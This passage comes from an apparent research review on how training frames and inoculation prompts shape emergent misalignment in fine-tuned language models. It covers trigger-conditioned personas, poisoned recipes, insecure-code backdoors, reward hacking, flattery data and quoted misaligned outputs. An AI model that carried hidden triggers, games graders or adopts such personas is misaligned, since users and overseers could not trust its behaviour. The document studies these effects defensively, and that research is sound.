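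For Sheeran, the figure was 22% with or without the notices. For the dentist, it was 30% (±20 points) after training on unmarked documents and 0% after training on marked ones. Penman also trained on much smaller sets, each with one paragraph about an invented person or thing and five paraphrases of it. The model rejected 1% of the claims about invented novelists with or without notices. For 50 other inventions, it rejected 7% of the claims without notices and 12% with them.

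These short runs partly address the worry about too many documents, since each lasted only 20 training steps. But Penman used ten times the learning rate of the long runs, so each step changed the model more, and the unmarked texts still produced almost complete acceptance. The Sheeran result also differs from the Llama result, where disclaimers reduced belief in egregious claims. The difference could come from the smaller model, the documents or how answers were scored.

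The model could still learn that the documents were fiction. Penman trained a separate module to alter the gradients during fine-tuning so that the model would learn a document's contents as fictional. After training on unmarked documents with this module, the model treated the claims as false in 76% to 94% of answers, depending on the set. A simpler method also worked on the Sheeran and dentist documents. It trained the model simultaneously on the documents and on answers from a copy that had been told the documents were fictional. The resulting model rejected the claims in at least 90% of cases. So the failure of the notices does not mean that the model cannot store a claim as false. It did not learn to do so from predicting the documents alone, but it did when it was also trained on answers that called the claims fictional.

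### Depictions of misbehaving AI

The effect may extend from facts to behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying the amount of text about AI systems in the training data. They prompted each model as an AI assistant and had it choose between an acceptable and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios, such as deciding whether to make its successor loyal to itself. On questions based on articles about AI safety, a model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for a model trained on data filtered to remove most discussion of AI.

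This is what the content view predicts if much of the discussion was critical of the behaviour it described. But the filter also removed science fiction and general writing about AI, so the result cannot be attributed to warnings. Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents about misbehaving AI to another model's training data, and its rate of misaligned answers rose from 45% to 51%. On questions without matching documents, the rate stayed at 40%. Each question had two options, so a model choosing at random would score 50%. Documents about well-behaved AI had a far larger effect, lowering the rate from 45% to 9%. None of the added documents had labels indicating how to interpret them, so this is only indirect evidence about frames.

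### Why role-play is a problem for the simple view

In Slocum and colleagues' role-play chats, the assistant was told to pretend, but it stated the false claims just as it did in the other chats. Models trained on the role-play chats did not treat the claims as true. If models learned content whatever was said about it, the instruction to pretend should have made as little difference as the disclaimers. Slocum and colleagues suggest that, because of the instruction, training changed a part of the model that handles role-play and not the way it ordinarily answers questions.

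A defender of the content view can point out that the system prompt contained the false account. The assistant could draw most of its false statements from the prompt, so storing them in the weights would have reduced the training loss less. If this explanation is right, any prompt that supplied the false claims would make the model less likely to learn them, with or without an instruction to pretend.

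That explanation does not fully account for the other variants. The longer disclaimer also summarized the false account at the top of each document, yet it had little effect on plausible claims. A similar summary with an instruction to pretend had more effect, but it did not prevent belief entirely. Ordinary disclaimers in chats affected only the egregious claims, so the chat format was not sufficient either. The full effect appeared when a chat included both the false account and the instruction to pretend. Training on chats with the same account and label, but without that instruction, would show how much of the protection comes from the role-play.

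Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, give another kind of evidence that the claim alone does not determine what a model learns. They chose 12 recent events for which Qwen3.6-27B strongly preferred the true outcome, and generated two sets of training data for each, both asserting the same false outcome. The instructions for generating one set were to answer according to the false outcome and never admit that it was false. The instructions for the other described a coherent world in which that outcome was true, along with its consequences. They deleted the instructions before fine-tuning, so the model was trained only on the resulting text.

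All the models trained on false outcomes repeated them. For 11 of the 12 events, however, training on the text written under orders to assert a falsehood produced more misaligned behaviour on unrelated questions than training on the text written from within the imagined world. Ordinary filters for harmful content flagged almost nothing in either. Models trained on the first kind of text were more misaligned when an internal probe still ranked the true outcome above the false one, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that misalignment comes from training a model to assert what it does not believe.

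They found the same relationship with wrong answers to mathematics problems. The share of misaligned answers rose from 4% after training on mildly wrong answers to more than 60% after training on the most absurd ones. A model that learned only the content should have become worse at mathematics and otherwise stayed the same.

The intent view can explain this, since someone who knowingly gives absurd answers is probably not trying to help. But the two kinds of text differ in more than the writer's attitude. A simple word-counting classifier could tell them apart, and the imagined worlds supplied supporting detail that may have made the false outcomes easier to believe. A defender of the content view could therefore attribute the difference in results to what the texts contained, but would have to give up the simple form of the view, in which a false claim has the same effect whatever surrounds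 it.

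## The view that models learn to tie the behaviour to its frame

In Slocum and colleagues' role-play chats, the false claims stayed within the pretence. On the frame view, framed training usually has this effect because the model learns to produce the behaviour when the frame is present. The behaviour returns when the frame does, so the model has not adopted the writer's attitude. But the behaviour that returns can be much broader than anything in the training data, so the model has learned more than to repeat certain words.

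Dubiński and colleagues propose that fine-tuning lowers the loss both by shifting a model's general tendencies and by creating tendencies that depend on context, such as a code template or an instruction to role-play. They suggest that a frame moves learning from the general tendencies to the context-dependent ones. The result can be conditional misalignment, which appears only when a prompt shares features with the training data. Context also affected GPT-4o models trained on the plain insecure-code dataset, which has no deliberate frame. These models gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, but 65% of the time when the wording of the questions suggested a coding task.

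A toy model shows how training could divide the learning. Suppose that fine-tuning changes the log-odds of a bad reply by

$$b + k\,w\,f$$

where $b$ is the general tendency, $w$ is the tendency tied to the frame, $f$ is 1 when the frame is present and 0 otherwise, and $k$ measures how prominently the model represents the frame. Both $b$ and $w$ start at zero. If every training example has the frame, training that raises $b$ by $g$ raises $w$ by $kg$. The log-odds then rise by $g(1+k^2)$ with the frame and by $g$ without it, so the share of the change that remains without the frame is

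$$\frac{1}{1+k^2}$$

With a prominent frame ($k = 3$), only a tenth of the change carries over to ordinary conversation. Harmless examples without the frame reduce this further, because they lower $b$ without changing $w$. But if the training data alternate between $n$ unrelated frames, each with its own $w$, the share becomes $1/(1+k^2/n)$, or 99% for $k = 3$ and $n = 1{,}000$. The calculation does not depend on what the frame means, so an irrelevant sentence repeated in every example could confine the behaviour as well as a good reason for it would.

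### Ordinary questions in classroom wording

Dubiński and colleagues wrote an educational control prompt that can separate the frame view from the weaker form of the intent view, because it resembles the training requests but lacks their purpose. They put each of the usual questions about wishes, money, and women and men after a sentence about preparing materials for a class. After the question came the note "The answer you will write does not intentionally contain errors" and an assurance that the purposes were legitimate. The note is the opposite of the one in Giordani's examples, which states that the vulnerabilities are intentional.

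GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational control gave misaligned answers to 7.1% of these classroom questions but to almost none of the plain ones. One of them answered the question about women and men with "Women belong in the kitchen." Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to either kind of question, so the classroom wording does not cause such answers by itself. Dubiński and colleagues used a stricter standard for misalignment than Tan and colleagues did, counting only answers that scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

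Tan and colleagues had already found that a simpler system prompt, "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", led educational models to give misaligned answers a small fraction of the time. The original GPT-4.1 never did so with the same prompt. The prompt contains no note about legitimate purposes, so the models had not tied their behaviour to such a note alone.

These results cast some doubt on the idea that giving a model a good reason to write insecure code leaves its character unchanged. An assistant that wrote vulnerable code only to help teachers would have no reason to insult women in front of a class. But GPT-4o hardly showed the effect. Only 0.3% of its answers to the classroom questions were misaligned, and 0.4% of its answers to questions set inside a template for web-application code. Nobody has explained why the two models differ.

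Even in GPT-4.1, the frame did more than move the misalignment to another context. In a repeat of the experiment, models trained on the plain insecure code gave misaligned answers to 57.7% of ordinary questions and 64.1% of classroom questions. Models trained on educational requests did so for 0.2% and 8.0%. If the frame had only hidden the misalignment, the classroom wording should have brought back a rate near 64%, but the rate was about one eighth of that. On the intent view, this is because the innocent purpose prevented most of the change. However, the classroom wording only imitates the training requests and contradicts them about errors, so a closer imitation might bring back more misalignment.

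A defender of the intent view could also explain the remaining 8%. People who insist that their purposes are legitimate sometimes have other purposes, and a model might learn that the assistant in such exchanges is malicious. The model would then infer intent separately for each setting, which makes the two views hard to tell apart. The views still differ about which prompts should bring the behaviour back. If the model inferred intent, those prompts should share the meaning of the original frame.

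### Contexts that nobody wrote as frames

Models can tie behaviour to a context even when the training data do not explain it. Dubiński and colleagues generated recipes in which the fish dishes contained a poison, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod, and all the other dishes were safe. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture in which 20% of the recipes were poisonous. The model gave no misaligned answers to three ordinary questions, but it gave them 8.7% of the time when a bored user was on a fishing trip and 4.3% of the time when a user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry. GPT-4.1 separated the two contexts less well, and gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even when 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

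Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful chat had a stronger effect. Models trained on the mixture looked safe on the usual questions even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, with misalignment below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. When Dubiński and colleagues added a system prompt asking for answers in the form of a Python string, the rates at 90% insecure code were 25.0% and 43.3%. At 20% insecure code, they were still 22.3% and 31.2%. The toy model accounts for this pattern because the chat examples reduce the general tendency while the tendency tied to code continues to grow.

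Training GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of harmless chat after the insecure code left much less misalignment. The model gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python instruction, which is about ten times the rate without it but still very low. So if models tie bad behaviour to a context, later harmless training can weaken the tie, at least for this model and trigger.

In all these experiments, the harmful answers that reappeared were about subjects far from recipes and code. If the models had learned only a narrow habit, their harmful answers would have stayed close to the subjects they were trained on. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", different characters for different contexts.

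### A persona behind a format and a prompt

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 models on a dataset that never names Adolf Hitler but includes 90 questions with answers that match his biography, such as Wagner for the favourite composer. Each of these questions comes with an instruction to put the answer between special start and end tags. Another 3,000 examples are ordinary instructions and maths problems. The trained models normally identified as ChatGPT, but when a question included the tag instruction, they could answer as Hitler and became broadly misaligned.

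Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This prompt gives an innocent reason for the strange answers, much as the educational requests do for insecure code. They then asked each model its name 1,000 times, always with the tags, and counted the answers that contained "Hitler".

| Training | No system prompt at test | Inoculation prompt at test |
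|---|---|---|
| Without the inoculation prompt | 31% | 0% |
| With the inoculation prompt | Usually between 0% and 1% | Near 100% |

When prompted with the same sentence, models trained without it stopped showing the persona, while models trained with it showed the persona almost every time. The sentence means the same thing in both cases, so the difference must come from what the models learned to associate with it. The persona also appeared more often with the prompt than it had without inoculation.

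Broader misalignment changed in the same direction, but much less. Without a system prompt, the inoculated models gave misaligned answers 6% of the time, compared with 11% for models trained without the inoculation prompt. With that prompt restored, the inoculated models' rate rose to 13%. These averages exclude one of the ten inoculated models, in which inoculation failed to suppress the persona.

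### Triggers with the opposite meaning

The inoculated models also often claimed to be Hitler when the system prompt was "Never adopt any unexpected characters". This is hard to reconcile with the models having understood the original prompt as a reason to answer as Hitler, since the new prompt should remove that reason and forbid the behaviour. A model that had tied the persona to talk of unexpected characters would claim to be Hitler under both prompts.

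Some of the other triggers are weaker evidence. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" made some inoculated models claim to be Hitler 90% of the time and others never. But it also raised the rate from 31% to 69% in models trained without inoculation, so its effect may not come from a resemblance to the training prompt.

A second inoculation prompt, which told the model to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might have done, gave a different result. Without a system prompt, none of the models trained with it claimed to be Hitler, but they did so in about 90% of answers when the prompt was restored. Deleting "well-known" or "20th-century" changed the prompt's meaning and stopped the persona from appearing. A paraphrase about answering a "personal inquiry" in the manner of a "notable figure from the 20th century" kept the meaning and brought the persona back. In this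 case the model seems to have tied the persona to the prompt's meaning rather than its exact wording. Dubiński and colleagues say that their two prompts illustrate a range of possible results and do not establish a general pattern.

Experiments with insecure code gave similarly mixed evidence. Tan and colleagues trained models on it with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Dubiński and colleagues trained eight more GPT-4.1 models the same way and found that they gave misaligned answers with harmless system prompts, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The highest rates came from a prompt telling the model not to worry about offending politically correct people. These prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on models trained on secure code. Tan and colleagues found that even "You write secure code" could cause misaligned answers.

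But the trigger cannot be sentence form alone. In Tan and colleagues' tests, the prompt "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless assistant" did not make the inoculated models misaligned, although it has nearly the same form as the training prompt. The models may be responding to the prompt's meaning, or the phrase may be so common in their earlier training that it produces the usual assistant behaviour regardless of later training.

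The Obvious Lies dataset gives clearer evidence that models can miss a frame's meaning. Dubiński and colleagues filled it with confidently wrong answers to trivia questions, such as that Mars is the 47th planet from the Sun. The system prompt in every example instructed the model to answer trivia wrongly and to handle everything else "truthfully and helpfully". They trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers written by another model, Qwen3-32B, and then asked it about wishes and money under the same system prompt. It gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time, compared with almost never before training. A model that had learned the behaviour together with the frame's meaning would have lied only about trivia, as the prompt instructed.

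### Sentences that explain nothing

If a model needs only a recognizable pattern to tie a behaviour to a frame, a frame that gives no reason for the behaviour should sometimes work. Riché and Warncke (2026) tested this in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. They use "conditionalization" to mean that a model shows a trait much more strongly when prompts contain a pattern from its training data than on varied prompts that lack it. They repeated earlier fine-tuning experiments but added irrelevant sentences to the training prompts, including a perfume designer persona and the fact that Venus spins clockwise.

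One such sentence significantly reduced the broad misalignment caused by insecure code. In an experiment with bad medical advice, a chess player persona partly suppressed misalignment without reducing the bad advice. Models trained on insecure code also looked less misaligned when they were tested with a different standard system prompt from the one used in training. But in the experiment with Spanish answers in capital letters, irrelevant sentences made both traits spread more strongly to unrelated questions.

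Riché and Warncke also replaced a fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of rewordings. In the insecure-code experiment, the reduction in misalignment disappeared. The toy model predicts this if each wording acts as a separate frame. If the language model had tied its misalignment to the rewordings' shared meaning, varying the words should have made little difference. These results come from single training runs of weaker models, and some rewordings may have called for the trait less effectively than the original.

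The educational control seems to contradict the rewording result, because its requests vary in wording and stated purpose and still protect GPT-4.1 on ordinary questions. But both of Giordani's examples end with the same note, so the dataset may contain a fixed pattern. Training on educational requests without that note would show whether the varied reasons are enough to protect the model.

In a small experiment, Bejjani (2026), in *Inoculating language models against misalignment*, trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on risky financial advice, using different inoculation prompts. Dubiński and colleagues report that the prompts that best prevented misalignment when removed after training also triggered it most strongly when restored, with a nearly perfect correlation. The frame view predicts this if a better frame makes more of the learned behaviour depend on the frame being present.

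*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports evidence against complete transfer. In three 6.9-billion-parameter models, strong inoculation reduced misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less. Prompts that asked for the bad trait worked better than placebo prompts, and some of the protection remained when the inoculation prompt was used at test time. If training had only tied the misalignment to the prompt, restoring the prompt should have removed the protection. Like the 8% in the classroom test, this result suggests that a frame can prevent some learning as well as hide some of it.

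### Replies that the model wrote itself

In the main classroom experiment, GPT-4.1 trained on replies that another model had written. Dubiński and colleagues also tried on-policy data, which is text written by the model being trained. They had the model produce bad replies in response to the frame, then trained it on those replies with the frame in place. Such replies are already fairly probable given the frame, so the model has less to learn. To leave it something to learn from Obvious Lies, they applied arbitrary filters, such as rejecting every reply that contained a word beginning with "a".

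The table gives the rates of misaligned answers when the test prompt included the training prompt or, for the educational datasets, wording that imitated it.

| Training data | Model | Replies from another model | Model's own replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious Lies | GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| Obvious Lies | Qwen3-32B | About 12% | About 12% |
| Obvious Lies, with a longer system prompt | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 2.1% |
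| Obvious Lies, with a longer system prompt | Qwen3-32B | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| Insecure code for educational purposes | GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 0% |
| Bad security advice for educational purposes | GPT-4.1 | 11.6% | 0% |
| Bad security advice for educational purposes | Qwen3-32B | 3.3% | 1.3% |

On-policy data removed the classroom effect in GPT-4.1, and it did so again when Dubiński and colleagues generated the insecure code in a slightly different way. Without the educational frame, training on GPT-4.1's own insecure code made it misaligned on 28.7% of ordinary questions, and training on its own bad security advice made it misaligned on 76.8%. The frame prevented this, and this time no misalignment appeared when the classroom wording returned. This supports the intent view better than the original classroom test did.

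Qwen3-32B usually benefited little from training on data it had written, but Dubiński and colleagues varied the data more finely and found that less probable answers led to more misalignment in both Qwen and DeepSeek. They collected wrong trivia answers from five models and sorted them by their probability under the model being trained. With the inoculation prompt, DeepSeek's misalignment rose from 0.2% after training on the most probable answers (average loss 0.53) to 8.7% after training on answers with an average loss of 1.60. Qwen's rose from 2.7% to 15.8%. An earlier comparison of only two data sources may have missed the effect in Qwen because the other model's answers were not much less probable under Qwen than its own.

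Reasoning might also help, because a written chain of thought can include the innocent explanation, such as that the user wants a wrong answer as part of a game. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on Qwen's lies, with Qwen's reasoning either included or deleted. When tested with the training prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time after training with the reasoning and 6.3% without it.

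They compare both figures with the 18.4% from the earlier experiment, but most of the drop cannot come from training on the reasoning, since the rate was still only 6.3% when the reasoning was deleted. The earlier dataset also limited answers to 8 words, while the new ones required at least 20. The fairer comparison is between 6.3% without the reasoning and 3.1% with it. Training Qwen3-32B on DeepSeek's reasoning did not help. Its rate was 17.0%, slightly above the 15% to 16% in the earlier experiment.

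These experiments approximate some conditions of reinforcement learning, where a model also trains on its own outputs and often on its own reasoning. But Dubiński and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, so the size of the effect in reinforcement learning remains unknown.

### Insecure code outside the frame

The frame view is weakest at explaining the narrow behaviour that the training data demonstrate. Tan and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt still wrote insecure code when the prompt was removed, although they rarely gave misaligned answers to other questions. If models tied everything they learned to the frame, the insecure code should have become rare too.

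A coding request alone may be enough to cue insecure code. The test requests resembled those in the training data, and the models wrote insecure code less often for two public collections of programming problems with a different style. Another possible explanation is that the prompt affected only the traits it describes, since it describes malice and doesn't mention code. This can't explain the educational models, which also wrote insecure code unasked, although every vulnerability in their training data had been explicitly requested. If the frame view is right about them, they tied their misalignment to the classroom but their insecure code to programming in general.

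## Does inoculation prompting work through intent or through lower surprise?

The models that kept writing insecure code after training with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" came from experiments on inoculation prompting. In this method, researchers add an instruction to the training prompts that requests an unwanted trait, then leave it out at test time. The instruction often states an intention, so why the method works bears on whether models learn intentions at all.

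Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the solutions to short maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. They trained one GPT-4.1 model on these solutions with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", another with "You always capitalize your responses", and a third without an instruction. They then removed the instructions and gave each model 100 requests unrelated to the training problems. The model trained without an instruction answered in Spanish and in capitals. The model trained with the Spanish instruction answered in English, and the model trained with the capitals instruction answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

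The method also works when only some of the examples have the unwanted trait. After training on solutions that were half in Spanish and half in French, GPT-4.1 answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When Tan and colleagues added the instruction to speak Spanish only to the Spanish examples, the model reliably answered in French.

The two traits did not always separate completely. The Spanish instruction also made GPT-4.1 learn capitals less well. In a version of the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, adding "Be concise" to one neutral test prompt raised the share of answers in English capitals from 35% to 75%.

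### A malicious instruction and a better-behaved model

Tan and colleagues also applied the method to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. The first was the insecure code. The second showed reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task. They built the third themselves from unpopular aesthetic preferences. In it, users ask about taste in music, colours or architecture, and the assistant says it likes out-of-tune recorder solos or Soviet-era housing blocks. These replies are harmless, yet GPT-4.1 became broadly misaligned after training on them. Training on a matching set of popular preferences did not have this effect.

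Tan and colleagues added the same system prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", to each dataset. The resulting models gave far fewer misaligned answers when tested without the prompt than models trained on the plain data. GPT-4.1-mini and a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The GPT-4.1 models kept their narrow habits, including the odd tastes.

This is hard to explain if models adopt the stance stated in their training text. If they did, training on thousands of replies attributed to a malicious assistant should make a model worse than training on the same replies without the attribution, because the instruction describes a worse assistant than the data do, especially for the recorder solos. The educational control suggested that a model might need an innocent reason for its bad behaviour, but here a malicious reason also protected the model.

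### Explaining away and lower surprise

Tan and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a model trained on the plain data infers malice from the replies, even from the strange tastes, and moves away from its usual helpful character. The instruction supplies another cause for the malice. An assistant that acts badly because a system prompt instructs it to may be decent without that prompt, so the examples are weak evidence of its default character. This is explaining away again, but here obedience, rather than a good purpose, accounts for the bad behaviour.

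The second explanation does not mention character. Training changes a model to the extent that the examples differ from what it already predicts, and the instruction makes the replies less surprising. If the model gives the next token a probability of $p$, the slope of the loss $L$ on that token with respect to the token's logit $z$ (its score before the softmax) is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = -(1-p)$$

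If the instruction raises the probability of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.5, the loss on that word falls by 85%, from 4.6 to 0.69. The size of the gradient on the word's logit falls by only about half, from 0.99 to 0.5.

These figures describe a single training step, and the effect of a whole run can be larger. Suppose the Spanish word appears at this point in 90% of the training replies, and training continues until the model predicts it 90% of the time. The log-odds of the word then have to rise by 6.8 without the instruction, but by only 2.2 with it. Even if all of the 2.2 rise carries over to prompts without the instruction, the word's probability there goes from 0.01 to about 0.08, whereas training without the instruction would have raised it to 0.9.

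The same arithmetic could solve the puzzle about malice. If the instruction raised the probability to 99%, above the 90% in the data, training would push the probability down, and the model would end up less likely to use the word than before training. So an instruction that exaggerates the trait can protect a model better than an accurate one.

In one formal treatment the two explanations become the same. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measures how far an instruction $s$ accounts for a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ by the rise in the reply's log-probability under the untrained model:

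$$A(y) = \log \frac{p(y \mid x, s)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

The numerator is the probability of the reply with the instruction, and the denominator is its probability without it. Because the instruction already raises the reply's probability, training with it in place only has to account for the remaining increase. *Anatomy of Post-Training* calls this explaining away. For the Spanish word, $A$ is 3.9, which equals the fall in the loss.

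The two explanations predict different results when a prompt makes a reply more probable without making malice a worse explanation for it. Suppose a malicious assistant would write a particular reply, word for word, with a probability of one in a million, and a benign assistant with a probability of one in 50 million. A prompt that revealed the names and layout of the code might make the reply 1,000 times as probable for both. The loss on the reply would fall by 6.9 nats, but a malicious assistant would still be 50 times as likely as a benign one to write it. This prompt should protect the model if any reduction in surprise is enough, but not if the prompt must also supply another cause for the malice.

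### Placebos, single words and owls

Tan and colleagues compared four system prompts on the insecure code. The "malicious, evil" prompt protected GPT-4.1, and so did a more specific one describing a model whose code "often has a subtle error of some sort" but which is otherwise helpful, honest and harmless. A placebo prompt that shared much of the specific prompt's wording but did not mention errors gave no protection, and neither did a meaningless string of characters.

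The placebo result is evidence against the idea that any fixed sentence in the training prompt protects the model, although Riché and Warncke found that some irrelevant sentences do. The result does little to distinguish between Tan and colleagues' two explanations, because the placebo neither gives a cause for the flaws nor makes flawed code much more likely.

An experiment with a hidden trigger shows that an instruction also has to fit the data. In the training set, 6,000 requests contained the trigger, a special sequence of characters, and received insecure code, while 6,000 others lacked it and received secure code. The plain "malicious, evil" prompt did much less to stop the trigger from causing misalignment than a prompt describing an assistant that is malicious only when the user's message contains an unusual token. Both explanations can account for this, because the plain prompt is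 wrong about half the examples, and training on the secure half teaches the model to disregard it.

The effect of changing a single word is harder to explain by intent. When the models were trained on insecure code with "You are malicious", they gave almost no misaligned answers afterwards, but "You are evil" protected them significantly less well, even though the two sentences give nearly the same reason for bad behaviour. The surprise explanation can account for the difference if "malicious" makes deliberately flawed code more probable than "evil" does. Comparing the loss on the training replies under each sentence would test this.

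The clearest evidence that stance can be irrelevant comes from subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's trait from seemingly unrelated data. Tan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 that it loved owls and had it write about 30,000 lists of numbers. Another copy trained on those lists named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from about 10% before training. All the inoculation prompts that mentioned owls prevented the increase, including one that began "You hate owls", but a prompt about loving birds did not.

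If the model were inferring a motive behind the lists, a love of birds should have explained them better than a hatred of owls. Tan and colleagues suggest that training made the word "owl" more prominent, and that any mention of owls in the prompt already had this effect. They call the results preliminary. Lists of numbers may also differ from insecure code because the lists express no purpose a reader could recognize.

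### Alice and Bob

To test whether an instruction needs a meaning at all, Tan and colleagues gave two system prompts invented meanings. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German when the system prompt was "You are Alice." and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob." They then trained the model on German replies only, with different system prompts, and checked which language it used when given the Bob prompt.

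After training with "You are a helpful assistant.", the model spoke German as Bob too. After training with "You are Alice.", it still spoke Spanish as Bob, as it did after training with "You always speak German." The name had become as good an inoculation prompt as the plain instruction. When Tan and colleagues skipped the first stage and trained the model on German replies with "You are Alice.", it spoke German as Bob.

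The sentence "You are Alice." states no purpose, and it began to protect the model only once the model expected German after it, as the surprise explanation predicts. The experiment is also a problem for a simple frame view. The same fixed sentence appeared in the training prompts in both cases, but it confined the German to prompts containing it only when the model already expected German there.

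Explaining away can also describe this result if Alice counts as a cause and the model attributes the German to her. But "intent" then means anything that makes the reply expected, so the two explanations no longer compete.

The effect also differed between the two names. In one version of the experiment, Tan and colleagues trained the model to associate Alice with capital letters and Bob with Spanish, then trained it on Spanish replies in capitals. "You are Bob." worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice." was much weaker than an instruction to use capitals, and the average log-probability of answers in ordinary Spanish stopped rising at around −5, a probability below 1%.

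### Prompts that draw out the behaviour

If inoculation works through lower surprise, the prompts that most strongly draw out the behaviour before training should protect the model best. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this in a second paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, written independently of Tan and colleagues' work. They trained small models on four kinds of flawed data and measured how well each prompt's effect before training predicted its protection.

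| Unwanted behaviour in the training data | Model | Correlation between drawing out the behaviour and preventing it |
|---|---|---|
| Code that passes the visible test and fails on other inputs | Mixtral Instruct | 0.57 |
| Higher scores for restaurant reviews that mention ambiance | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.90 |
| Agreement with users about greatest common divisors, right or wrong | Gemma 2B Instruct | 0.57 |
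| Insulting replies to posts on Reddit | Qwen2-7B base | 0.69 |

These correlations mean that a prompt's initial effect accounts for between a third and four fifths of the variation in protection. They would be weaker among plausible inoculation prompts alone, because Wichers and colleagues also included neutral and irrelevant instructions, such as "Answer in English", which neither draw out the behaviour nor prevent it.

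Inoculation prompts gave substantial protection in several settings. In the restaurant reviews, every training example that mentioned ambiance had a high score, and the test data reversed this pattern. The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost by training on the skewed data. For the coding problems, Wichers and colleagues also trained Qwen2-7B base on solutions that all cheated. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model then wrote more correct solutions than before training. It had apparently learned how to write usable code and follow instructions from these solutions, without learning as much of the cheating.

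Wichers and colleagues turned the surprise explanation into a formula. In simplified notation, the change in a trait on ordinary prompts is

$$T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}} = c\,(T^{*} - T_{\text{prompted}})$$

where $T^{*}$ is the level of the trait that training rewards, $T_{\text{prompted}}$ is the level that the untrained model already shows with the inoculation prompt, and $c$ is the share of the change that carries over once the prompt is gone. A prompt that matches the data makes the bracket zero, and one that exaggerates the trait makes it negative.

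They tested the formula by training GPT-4.1 mini on replies with pairs of mild traits. When the replies were playful and brief, inoculating against brevity removed almost all of the brevity and kept most of the playfulness. When the replies were empathetic and playful, inoculating against playfulness also prevented the model from learning empathy. Asking for playful replies also makes them more empathetic, so the prompt had already supplied both traits. The formula predicts this result, while an explanation based on malice doesn't apply to it.

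The experiment also gives an estimate of $c$. Wichers and colleagues compared the changes with and without the prompt for eight traits in four training runs, and $c$ was consistently close to 1. Nearly everything the model learned with the prompt also appeared without it. If the frame view were right, most of the change should have appeared only with the prompt. The protection here seems to have come from the model learning less of the trait, although a preference for playful replies may spread more easily than a tendency to give malicious ones.

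Some results fit the formula poorly. None of the inoculation prompts made Qwen2-7B base cheat before training, but all of them protected it to some degree. A prompt that showed Mixtral an example of cheating also produced no cheating before training, yet it was one of the better inoculation prompts. But the rate of cheating is a crude measure of surprise, because a prompt could make a cheating solution a thousand times as probable and still leave it too rare to appear in a few hundred samples.

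The experiment with greatest common divisors gives some support to the intent explanation. In the training data, the user is always right, and the assistant praises the user and confirms the answer. Most prompts stating that the user was correct reduced later agreement with wrong answers, but an instruction to *say* that the user was correct worked poorly. Agreeing with a user who really is right is honest, while confirming answers on command is still flattery. How strongly the prompts elicit agreement does not fully explain this pattern, because three prompts that elicited it strongly gave little protection.

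But small changes in wording had effects that a theory of motives would not predict. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was much more effective than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Prompts that asked for praise reduced praise in later answers, but the model still agreed with wrong solutions. The protection seems mostly limited to the part of a reply that the prompt makes more likely.

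### Inoculation without an instruction

Removing the instruction tests more directly whether stated intentions matter. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replaced the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model. They trained one adapter to produce only the unwanted trait and froze it. With that adapter attached, they trained a second adapter on data that had both the unwanted trait and a useful trait. They then discarded the first adapter and kept the second.

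Riché and colleagues tried this in nine setups with five model families. On average, the basic version suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly than inoculation prompting but preserved less of the useful trait. The confidence intervals are too wide to say how large the advantage is. In most setups, the attached adapter lowered the initial loss on the training data. A random adapter of the same size gave no protection, and one that carried an unrelated trait gave much less than the proper adapter.

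Three setups used traits that an instruction could not draw out, and they distinguish between the two explanations better than most of the prompt experiments. In one, Riché and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on French answers in a cipher that shifts each letter by an amount that depends on its position in the word. They wanted the model to learn French but not the cipher. The inoculation prompt stated the full rule, which explained why the answers looked as they did. But before this training the model could not apply the rule, so the prompt did not make the enciphered text predictable, and inoculation prompting failed. With the adapters, the model learned French without reliably learning the cipher.

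In another setup, the unwanted trait was hate speech, and the model had safety training. The inoculation prompt ordered the model to include a hateful sentence in every reply. The model refused, and training with the prompt did not prevent it from learning hate speech. The surprise explanation predicts this failure, because the order had not made hateful replies likely. A careful version of the intent explanation also predicts it. A decent assistant would refuse such an order, so one that complies is probably not decent, even though it was ordered to comply.

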